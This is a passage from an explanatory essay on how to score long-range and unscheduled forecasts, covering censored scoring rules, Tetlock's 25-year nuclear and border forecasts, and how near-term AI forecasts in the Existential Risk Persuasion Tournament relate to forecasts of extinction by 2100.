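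Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. The forecasts looked too low whenever Lehmann scored them before all the due dates had passed. They matched how often the events happened only after the last due date.

The bias also appears in real data, even when few questions are long-range. Lehmann examined all 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Metaculus by August 2024. Only 35 had due dates after that, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 raised the apparent frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

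Scientists' forecasts can be misread in the same way. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had given less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. Ridgecrest alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because a fair test would also count all the places that haven't had a large earthquake, and they have until 2038 to have one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a similar error in checking forecasts only after a disaster. If people check flood forecasts only after a flood, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem to have underestimated the danger.

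The simplest remedy is to ignore every question whose due date hasn't passed, even if it has already resolved. This removes the bias, which Metaculus also adjusts for in its published track record. But in the example, it means scoring none of the 100 questions until 2050. On a real site, most of the remaining questions have short horizons, so they are a poor test of long-range forecasting.

### Exaggerating for early points

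Forecasters can also learn to take advantage of early resolution. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening this year and a 20% chance of happening next year, so the honest forecast is 40%. The site awards points when the question resolves, and a forecaster cares twice as much about this year's points as next year's. An early "yes" counts double, so "yes" has a total weight of 2 × 20 + 20 = 60. "No", which can only resolve next year, also has a weight of 60. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's best answer is therefore 50%.

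The formula in this example comes from *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026), which also looks for the effect on Metaculus. It compares questions with a scheduled answer, such as who will win an election, with questions about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. To avoid the bias in the previous example, it uses only questions that must have resolved by the time the data was collected. When forecasters said 25%, the scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and the unscheduled ones 17.1%.

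The difference remained when Hoga and Lehmann made the comparison within each of 202 active forecasters' own forecasts and adjusted for subject. For events that happened 70% of the time, the average forecast was about 70% if the event had a scheduled date and 79% if it could happen early. Most of these forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and Hoga and Lehmann expect the exaggeration to be worse for longer ones.

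Forecasts may be too high because people overestimate how quickly things change, rather than because they are impatient. Hoga and Lehmann argue against this explanation using a small set of questions that ask whether something will *not* happen, on which forecasts were too low. But someone who overestimates change would also underestimate the chance that things stay the same, so these questions don't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a reader has reason to suspect that a Metaculus forecast of an unscheduled event is somewhat too high.

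Some forecasters are open about their motives. Sempere and Lawsen quote one of the best forecasters on another site, who was forecasting whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster reasoned that a "yes" would earn a lot of points soon, while a "no" would probably take years to resolve, and said, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then."

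A scoring rule can create the same temptation for someone who is perfectly patient. Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days until the question resolved. Sempere and Lawsen imagine a question with a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and a 90% chance of resolving "no" after a year. If the answer is "yes", the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it is "no", they are only 2/52 of it, and the forecaster can say 0% for the other 50 weeks. A forecaster who says *p* for the first two weeks can therefore expect a score of

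0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

This is lowest when *p* is 74%. Saying 74% gives an expected score of 0.026, while the honest 10% gives 0.081.

The remedy is to fix each day's weight in advance. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 of the score whatever happens, both terms have the same weight, and the best answer is the honest 10%. Metaculus does this by giving every day between an early resolution and the due date a score of zero. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the zeros, forecasters could say nearly 100% at first, when the question can only resolve "yes", and lower their forecasts later. The FAQ includes this explanation because correct forecasters are surprised to get small scores when a question resolves early.

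This flaw also affects the best evidence that forecasters have skill. Good Judgment's staff told Sempere and Lawsen that they had pointed out the problem to IARPA during the original tournament, but that other participants voted against fixing it. Some of superforecasters' advantage may therefore come from giving high probabilities early on questions of this kind, though Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect was small.

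### Scoring a curve

The unresolved questions also contain information. By 2027, 91 of the 100 events in the example had not happened, which should count against the person who said 90%. To use this information, a scorer needs to know how likely each forecaster thought it was that the event would not have happened yet, which can't be worked out from a single probability for 2050. The forecaster needs to give a *curve*, the probability that the event will have happened by the end of 2023, by the end of 2024, and so on.

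If a forecaster gave only one number, the scorer can fill in a curve by assuming the same risk every year. If the yearly risk is *f*, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *f*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *f*)^*T*. So the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

In the example, a 40% chance over 28 years works out to a constant yearly risk of 1.8%, and a 90% chance to 7.9%. The first forecaster therefore expected about 9 of the 100 events to have happened by 2027, and the second about 34.

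Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues note in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that people usually underestimate how fast risk accumulates. In their example, a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war comes to 63.4% over a century. Someone who averages the yearly risks gets 1%, though someone who adds them up gets 100%.

The formula also works only if the forecaster is sure of the yearly risk. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that the yearly risk of nuclear war is 2% and an even chance that it is zero. Their forecast for next year is 1%, but their forecast for the century should be 43%, because there is an even chance that no risk accumulates. The formula would turn their 1% into 63.4%, which overstates their forecast for the century. It is safer to ask for the curve at the start, as Lehmann recommends. If the Geological Survey had published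 a probability for each year, anyone could have scored its forecasts fairly at any time since 2008.

### The censored log score

Medical researchers have long had the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. An observation is *censored* if the researcher knows only that the event has not happened yet. The methods for handling such data are called *survival analysis*.

One of those methods, the *censored log score*, works well for forecasts. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability a forecaster gave to the event happening by time *t*, let *p*(*t*) be the probability they gave to it happening in year *t* itself, and let *c* be the date of scoring. Then:

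- if the event happened in year *t*, the score is −ln *p*(*t*)
- if it has not happened by *c*, the score is −ln(1 − *F*(*c*))

If the event hasn't happened yet, a forecaster who thought it would probably take a long time scores well, and one who expected it by now scores badly. Here is the same example scored at the end of 2027, with the nine events happening in the third year on average. Lower scores are better.

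| | The 9 that happened | The 91 that had not | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said 90% by 2050 | 2.70 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Said 40% by 2050 | 4.05 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The 90% forecaster still does better on the nine events that happened but loses more on the other 91, so the better forecaster comes out ahead 23 years before the due date.

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The censored log score is proper when everyone knows the scoring date in advance, because by the end of 2027 there are only six possible results. The event happened in one of the five years from 2023 to 2027, or it has not happened yet. The curve gives each result a probability, the six add up to 100%, and the rule is the ordinary log score on a question with six answers. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and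 colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea to adapt other scores, by cutting off the forecast at the same point as the data and then scoring it in the usual way.

Observation can also end at different times for different questions. In *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that the censored log score is still proper if, given what was already known about the question, the time at which observation ends is independent of when the event happens. A forecasting site would break this condition if it cancelled old questions on which nothing seemed to be happening. That would remove many of the "not yet" results and inflate the scores of people who had expected the events soon.

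Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) found in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* that the rule can also fail for events that may never happen. Cases with neither an event nor an end of observation never enter the average, so a forecaster can gain by giving too little probability to "never". A site can avoid this by counting every open question as "not yet" on the scoring date.

### Rules that look reasonable and are not

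Survival analysis is also a source of warnings. Rindt and colleagues showed that several popular scores for censored data are improper. One of them, the survival-CRPS, penalises a forecaster for every moment their curve is above zero before the event or below 100% after it. If the event hasn't happened when observation ends, only the first penalty applies.

Suppose a forecaster knows that the scoring date is the end of 2030 and believes there is a 10% chance of the event by then. They can still improve their expected score by drawing a curve that jumps to 100% on the last day. The jump removes the penalty for all later years if the event has happened, and it has no effect if the event hasn't happened, because scoring stops that day. The version that Jonkers and colleagues derive for a fixed date removes this incentive by ending both penalties on the scoring date.

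Forecasters often give a date instead of a curve. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), working on flood and strong-wind forecasts for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, found in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* that a scorer with a fixed cut-off can fairly score a median but not a mean. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, and the mean is the average of all the possible dates. The mean depends on how far off the latest dates are, and someone scoring in 2030 can learn nothing about dates after 2030. The median is a single date, so if it falls after the cut-off, the scorer can record it as "after 2030". Forecasters whose medians are 2045 and 2060 therefore get the same score.

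For those who prefer the Brier score, *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) suggests dropping each case from the calculation once its own observation period has ended. A scorer in 2027 could use this method to check everyone's curves for the first five years. Questions from 2022 or earlier would count, whether or not they had resolved, and questions from 2024 would have to wait until 2029. In the example, the 40% forecast would score 0.08 and the 90% forecast would score 0.14. This method is easier to explain than the censored log score, but it ignores when in the five years each event happened.

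### How little "not yet" can teach

Even with fair scoring, an outcome may provide little evidence about which forecaster is right. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 30% chance of happening by now and another gave it 5%. If it has happened, the first forecaster's probability for that outcome was 6 times the second's (30/5), so an observer who began with no preference would now think it 86% likely that the first is right. If it has not, the second's probability for that outcome was only 1.36 times the first's (95/70), and the observer would think it 58% likely that the second is right.

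Forecasts of rare events can take a long time to tell apart if the event doesn't happen. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of nuclear war at 2% and another puts it at 0.1%. Each year of peace is 0.999/0.98, or about 1.02, times as likely if the second person is right. Starting from even odds, it would take about 156 peaceful years in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the second person. A war in the first year would immediately give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the first.

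Historians of war face a version of this problem. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, counted 19 large wars between states from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Many scholars think the world became more peaceful after 1945. Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful as the real postwar period. The calm would have to last about 100 more years after 2003 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. With no large wars at all in that time, it would pass only a few decades sooner.

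*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that wars with at least 10 million casualties come 136 years apart on average, and concludes that 70 years without one is weak evidence about the chance of another world war. If such wars arrive at random at that rate, a 70-year period has about a 60% chance of containing none.

Scorers can learn faster by asking more questions. With 100 unrelated risks instead of one, they would reach odds of 20 to 1 in less than two years if none of the risks happened. In the 100-question example, the results after five years were about 24 million times as likely under the 40% forecaster's probabilities as under the 90% forecaster's. But if all 100 questions were about one subject, and so counted for only about three independent questions, the odds might be less than 2 to 1.

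Asking more questions doesn't help tell forecasters apart if their forecasts agree up to the scoring date. Suppose two people give an event the same probability of happening by each date up to 2030, when it reaches 10%, but one gives it 15% by 2050 and the other gives it 60%. Whatever happens by 2030, their scores that year will be the same. Jonkers and colleagues prove more generally that a censored score can determine a forecast only for the period scorers could observe.

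People who disagree about the distant future often agree about the next few years. Two advisers may both expect steady progress in AI until 2030 but disagree about whether a system that can do its own research will then cause a sudden acceleration. The most a scorer can do is look for earlier questions to which their theories imply different answers, as people who compile scorecards of AI forecasts have tried to do.

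### Forecasts of human extinction

The official's own question is the hardest to score. Her two advisers put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and 6%. If humanity survives to 2100, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0036, and the adviser who said 1% will have the better score. But survival is 99% likely under one forecast and 94% likely under the other, so it would favour the lower forecast by odds of only 1.05 to 1. Even the more extreme pair of forecasts, 0.1% and 25%, would give odds of only 1.33 to 1 after three-quarters of a century.

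If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to give a forecaster who put the chance at 6% a better score than one who put it lower. Track records can therefore only ever include the outcome in which humanity survives. In ordinary censoring, the scorer doesn't know the answer yet but may learn it later, whichever answer it is.

Nobody would be scored after human extinction, so no ordinary scoring rule gives people a reason to be honest about its probability. Someone who believes the risk is 6% and says *p* has a 94% chance of getting a Brier score of *p*² and a 6% chance of never getting a score. Lower Brier scores are better, so their best answer is 0%, whatever they believe. The log score has the same problem, because it also gives its best score to a person who said 0% and survived. Unscheduled events on Metaculus have the opposite problem, because the prospect of early points pushes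 forecasts up.

Pride, conscience and the wish to be useful may still keep forecasters honest, and the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had little else to rely on for these questions. But a site that included extinction questions in its rankings would slowly promote people who gave low answers, whether or not they were skilled. The official should give no credit for a good score on such a question.

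Money has a similar problem, since a prize is worthless to someone who is dead. A bet can avoid this if the sceptic pays first, and the pessimist spends the money and repays it with interest if humanity is still alive on an agreed date. But a 6% risk by 2100 is only about 0.08% a year, so the pessimist should accept an interest rate only about 0.08 percentage points higher than anyone else would. That difference is too small to notice among people's other reasons for borrowing. Such bets can test whether someone believes the world is likely to end within a few years, but not whether they believe the risk by 2100 is 6% or 1%.

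Scorers can make more progress with disasters that leave survivors. The tournament's question about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity can resolve "yes" while people are still alive to score it, and extinction would involve such a catastrophe unless humanity died out very slowly. So a person who gives extinction 6% should give catastrophe at least about 6%, and a forecaster whose catastrophe figures prove too high has probably overestimated extinction too. But accurate catastrophe forecasts don't show that a person's extinction forecasts are accurate. Two people could agree that the chance of such a catastrophe is 10%, while one thinks humanity would almost certainly recover and the other thinks it would more likely die out, and no scorer will ever see evidence that the second was right.

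## Whether skill lasts over 5 to 25 years in world politics

The official's forecaster earned good scores on elections, oil prices and ceasefires, all within twelve months. Trusting the same person about extinction by 2100 assumes that this skill lasts as the horizon grows from one year to most of a century and that it carries over from elections to pandemics and AI. It also assumes that the skill works for an event that has never happened, where the forecaster has no past frequency to start from.

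Forecasting skill can carry over to new topics without carrying over to longer time spans. Someone who forecasts elections well may do equally well on next month's ceasefires but be unable to predict which countries will exist in 2050. World politics is the best place to look for evidence of long-range skill, because many of the distant dates in Tetlock's study of experts have now passed.

### From one year to five

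In the study behind *Expert Political Judgment*, participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, as Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. One question might be whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. As a group, the experts did badly. They were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*.

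Some individuals, however, were consistently better than others. According to Steve LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, people who did better than others on short-term questions also did better on long-term ones and on questions outside their own field. On its face, this is evidence that forecasting skill carries over to longer time spans and other subjects.

But the book's long-term forecasts usually looked only three to five years ahead, and its short-term ones one or two, Tetlock told Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, and none of the 25-year ones had. So the result covers only the change from forecasts about one year out to forecasts about four years out.

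Accuracy fell even over that step. Tetlock later wrote that it "declined toward chance five years out", and that nobody had shown they could predict anything beyond the obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than "toward chance" had led him to expect.

Forecasters' accuracy depended on how they thought as well as what they knew. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: *hedgehogs*, who explain most things with one big idea, and *foxes*, who combine many small ones. LeCompte reports that foxes forecast better at both horizons, and that hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term questions in their own specialty. When events proved them wrong, hedgehogs changed their minds 19% as much as probability theory required, compared with 59% for foxes. A specialist with one theory of AI may therefore forecast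 2060 less accurately than their knowledge suggests.

Later work adds a little evidence. Kokotajlo quotes an analysis of the Good Judgment Project in which the same people tended to do well whatever the question's region, answer format or duration, but nearly all of those questions closed within a year. Muehlhauser cites an unpublished chart from the project in which superforecasters separated likely from unlikely events about as well 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before. Ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at 375 days. He thinks this is compatible with superforecasters' skill fading fairly slowly, though he adds that nobody can know. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* compared short-term and long-term questions on public forecasting sites and found too many confounding factors to draw a confident conclusion.

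In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave superforecasters laboratory tests other than forecasting, such as whether they judged similar cases alike. The superforecasters did as well as or better than less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. This suggests a general ability, but consistent judgments can still be wrong about the future.

### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

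Muehlhauser tried to test long-range skill without waiting for new forecasts to resolve, by using past forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them, even though people had made plenty of predictions about the year 2000.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. Another from the same year was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use at some time between 1971 and 1991. The early internet makes that forecast right if "wide" means thousands of people, but wrong if it means billions.

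Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. In 1967 someone predicted that about 232 million people in the United States would be 14 or older in 2000. Researchers found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There was usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, so a reader can't tell a good forecaster from one who chose easy questions. As far as Muehlhauser could find, nobody had gone back to check the forecasts in even the most prominent studies. The forecasters may have expected this, which would have given them little reason to be careful.

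Open Philanthropy paid for a new study of old forecasts, but the study treated every forecast as a claim about the year something would first happen. This led to some odd verdicts, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. He found nothing that avoided all of these problems, but thought Tetlock's work came closest.

### Bombs and borders

Tetlock's early project included a few questions with horizons of 10 and 25 years, and the last scorable ones came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues published the scores in 2024, in the paper where they warn how quickly a small yearly risk adds up. The scores are the most direct test so far of whether anyone can forecast world politics decades ahead.

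Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a country or a border would move. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a realistic chance of predicting well. They left out countries such as Iceland and Fiji, which would have made the questions too easy.

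The study defined experts by their careers, not their forecasting records. In 1988, four people agreed that a good portion of their professional life had involved nuclear weapons or their spread. In 1997, 11 people qualified as nuclear specialists and nine as border specialists, and the same person could be both. The 1997 instructions told participants to claim expertise only if they had written on the subject. The other participants were well-educated generalists.

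India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. India was only on the 1988 list and the other two were on both lists, so the answer to five of the 42 nuclear questions was "yes" after 25 years. The answer was also "yes" for nine of the 40 border questions, including ones about Sudan, Kosovo, and Russia and Ukraine. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" rows give the score from assigning every question the true frequency of "yes" answers, which nobody could have known in advance.

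| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over all three horizons, nuclear specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. Over 25 years, the specialists gave higher average probabilities than the others to countries that went on to test a weapon (72% against 52%) and lower ones to countries that didn't (9% against 13%). When specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

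One forecaster wrote in notes from 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away from doing so. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The pattern of forecasts suggests that this view was common among specialists and rare outside the field.

Border specialists had no such advantage. They averaged 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The specialists also gave lower probabilities than the generalists to the changes that did happen, 37% against 41% over 25 years.

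Accuracy also fell faster on borders, where each extra year added about 0.005 to the average Brier score, compared with about 0.002 for nuclear weapons. The difference seems to come from what the forecasters knew, because the questions grew harder by about the same amount on both subjects. Someone who knew only the base rates would have scored about 0.08 worse on the 25-year questions than on the 5-year questions for either subject.

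Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering of a nuclear bomb rests on much better-defined principles than the politics of secession. If they are right, the value of expertise at long range depends on the field. This matters for the official's choice because the study's specialists resemble the adviser who has spent ten years on pandemics and AI more than the one with the excellent scores. Whether the specialist adviser deserves extra weight may depend on whether the study of extinction risk, which has elements of both fields, is more like nuclear engineering or the study of secession.

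### What the specialists' lead rests on

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their data are weak. The study had only 15 nuclear specialists across both years, and people spent about a minute on each country. The scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, so someone who believed a risk was 4% had to answer 0% or 10%, and the instructions told them to round down. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. These zeros hardly affect Brier scores, but they would have produced infinite log scores, so the researchers replaced each zero with 1% for those calculations.

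The nuclear comparison has fewer independent cases than it appears to. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists with others on 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, but these involve only 23 countries and groups. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests count as a success five times, at 10 and 25 years for the 1988 forecasts and at all three horizons for the 1997 ones. Anyone who gave Pakistan a high probability within five years also had to give it a high probability within 25. So part of the apparent skill over decades is a single good judgment about Pakistan, scored repeatedly.

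The published averages and spreads imply that nearly 60% of the specialists' lead comes from about 8% of the forecasts, those about countries that had tested a nuclear weapon by the forecast date. The rest comes from giving lower probabilities to countries that had not. Some of those were easy cases, such as Sweden and Brazil, which had already abandoned their programmes. Including them makes it easier for everyone to beat the base rate, which gives Sweden and Pakistan the same probability.

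The researchers checked whether the specialists' lead depended on a few lucky turns of history. In 2022 they asked colleagues which outcomes that did not happen had been reasonably plausible, and only a nuclear-armed Iran qualified. Scoring the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb slightly increased the specialists' lead. Scoring them as if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed reduced it a little.

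A more basic limit for the official is that none of this tests track records. Nobody identified the best forecasters of 1988 from their earlier scores and then followed them for 25 years. Atanasov and Himmelstein distinguish expertise from forecasting skill, and they rank past accuracy first and expertise last among their five kinds of evidence for spotting good forecasters. Past scores might therefore predict 25-year accuracy better than a specialist's CV does, but they might do worse if they mostly reflect habits such as checking the news every day.

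The study also gives little evidence on whether skill transfers across subjects. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists with others only within the specialists' own field, so the results don't show whether the people who did best on questions about nuclear weapons also did well on those about borders.

### A war that hasn't happened

One set of questions comes closer to the official's problem. In 1997 participants also gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. This had happened only in August 1945, and never between two nuclear powers.

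| Average probability of nuclear use by | 2007 | 2022 | 2047 | 2097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No such attack had happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better. This is only weak evidence in their favour, because 25 years without an attack was only about 1.09 times as likely under their forecasts as under the others' (89% against 82%). If there had been a nuclear attack before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against the others' 0.73.

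Better scores on the first 25 years also don't help to choose a forecast for 2097, because the two groups' forecasts for that year agree. The specialists had thought an attack by 2022 less likely than the others did. But given that there was none, their average forecasts imply about a 20% chance of an attack between 2022 and 2047, compared with about 15% for the others. With 11 specialists this gap may be noise, but it shows that a group can score well for expecting calm in one period and still be gloomy about the next.

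The long-range answers depended heavily on theory. People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities than people who thought it was robust, and the correlation was 0.77 for the 100-year forecast.

### The sceptical reading

Tetlock and colleagues distinguish radical sceptics from moderate "meliorists", who think long-range forecasting is hard but sometimes possible. A sceptic can accept every number above and still think long-range skill is mostly an illusion.

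Sceptics argue that small events can send history in a new direction and that nobody can tell in advance which ones will. If so, forecasts should do well while things stay roughly as they are and fail when something large happens. The study covered slow-moving subjects in a fairly calm period, so its results would look encouraging even if they were right. Expertise was useless for forecasting borders, as the sceptics would expect. With dozens of possible subjects, it isn't surprising that specialists' existing opinions happened to suit the following 25 years in one of them, and there is only one run of history to test them against. Nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war in that period was close to zero, or was 5% and the world was lucky.

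The sceptics' most serious objection is that someone can score well for decades while misjudging the few catastrophes that may cause most of the harm in history. Nassim Taleb and colleagues called the superforecasting research a "masquerade" in 2022. They argued that estimating the chance of extreme events takes tools such as extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, very large events, and can't be done through contests resembling sports tournaments. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, deny that we must choose between training people to estimate probabilities and raising awareness of systemic risk. Extreme value theory also has trouble with the official's question, since there are no past human extinctions to learn from.

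### The moderate reading

The moderates have a simpler task because the radical claim is so sweeping. If nobody can forecast world politics beyond a few years, nuclear specialists shouldn't have beaten well-educated generalists at 10 and 25 years. They did, both on countries that tested weapons and on countries that didn't, even though they thought about each for only a minute and had no training, no prizes and a clumsy scale. Better conditions might have improved the forecasts further. But Tetlock and colleagues doubt that poor conditions explain the border specialists' failure, because the same conditions should have handicapped the nuclear specialists too but didn't.

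Sceptics reply that attentive newspaper readers could have dismissed most of the countries on the list. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the specialists still led when only the three countries that tested weapons counted as hard cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because scoring only the events that happened always favours whoever gave the higher probabilities. Their second check is stronger because it adds Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which intelligence agencies were watching in 1997 and which never tested a weapon. The specialists still came out ahead.

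The moderates also argue that giving a good forecaster no extra credibility at long range amounts to being certain that something will wipe out whatever made them good, and few people have grounds for that certainty. But the extra credibility could still be very small, and the moderates have no agreed way to decide how much to give at 75 years.

Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it to 100. On nuclear weapons, both groups would still beat someone who always says 50% after a century, but on borders they would lose that advantage soon after 50 years. Always saying 50% is easy to beat when events are this rare, however, and three horizons are little evidence for a curve extended to four times the longest one. The projection also assumes that the world keeps changing at the same rate.

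### Betting on the answer

Tetlock and colleagues want sceptics and moderates to design studies together and say beforehand what they expect, so that neither side can explain away every result. They measure the advantage of expertise as the average gap between experts' and non-experts' scores, divided by the standard deviation of that gap from question to question. For example, a sceptic might expect an advantage of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a moderate might expect 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

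Existing data can be used to test this imaginary bet. The advantage was 0.40 for nuclear weapons and −0.08 for borders. If both expectations follow a bell curve, the two results together are about 130 times as likely under the moderate's view. That figure treats the measurements as exact. Allowing for the error expected from 42 and 40 unrelated questions, it falls to between 2 and 3, and even this is too high because the questions overlap. Someone who began undecided would now give the moderate's view a probability of about 70%.

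More nuclear questions wouldn't change that figure much, because the two sides disagree about how many subjects are like nuclear weapons and how many are like borders, and the study has one of each. Scoring forecasts on other subjects would help more, and some of those forecasts may already exist. Muehlhauser's list of the original project's questions includes one about countries' defence spending over the following ten years.

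## Whether near-term AI forecasts show whom to trust on long-term ones

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about the long run, especially about AI. Both groups also answered questions about the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored all participants' 2022 forecasts on them.

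### The first 38 questions

The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Overall, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

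Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Such rules are hard to beat on questions about unlikely events that don't happen or quantities that move slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

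The groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows cover scores on standard tests for language models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
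| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were unrelated, they would be about 65 times as likely under the specialists' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast AI improves in general, and if they amount to a single question, the ratio is nearer 3. The specialists were also wrong, though by less. Someone who had adopted their 8.6% for the Olympiad result would have been almost as surprised by it as someone who had adopted the superforecasters' 2.3%.

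Specialists did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. In both AI and green technology, specialists seem to have expected more progress than superforecasters did, and they were more accurate on AI, where progress was fast. This makes it harder to attribute their lead on AI to knowledge alone.

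### A correlation of about zero

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with the risk estimates they had given for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Accurate people did not tend to give either low or high answers about 2100, so this result gives the official no reason to treat her forecaster's 1% as the view that good judgment leads to.

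Finding no correlation is much weaker evidence that none exists. Suppose the true correlation between short-range accuracy and a particular view of 2100 is 0.4. Because luck affects accuracy scores, researchers would observe that correlation multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability. If the Good Judgment figures are a fair guide, 38 unrelated questions would give a reliability of about 0.67 and an observed correlation of about 0.33. With all 169 participants included, chance alone rarely produces a correlation above 0.15, so the organisers would have noticed. But questions about AI tests tend to turn out the same way, as do questions about green technology. If the 38 questions were equivalent to only three independent ones, the reliability would be about 0.14 and the observed correlation about 0.15, and the organisers would miss it about half the time.

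Two forecasters with opposite tendencies could also end up with the same total score. Someone who expects the world to stay much as it is would have scored well on questions about disasters that didn't happen and badly on those about AI tests, while someone who expects upheaval would have done the reverse. Scoring the AI questions separately would avoid this, but the headline outcomes all surprised people in the same direction, so the ranking would mostly separate those who had expected fast progress from those who hadn't.

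### Extreme only at long range

Karger and colleagues noticed something else about the participants who were most worried about AI. Their long-range forecasts were particularly extreme, but their short-range forecasts were not. (They also overestimated how high other people's long-range figures would be.)

Karger and colleagues think the participants may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and shown less restraint as the risk of an embarrassing score fell.

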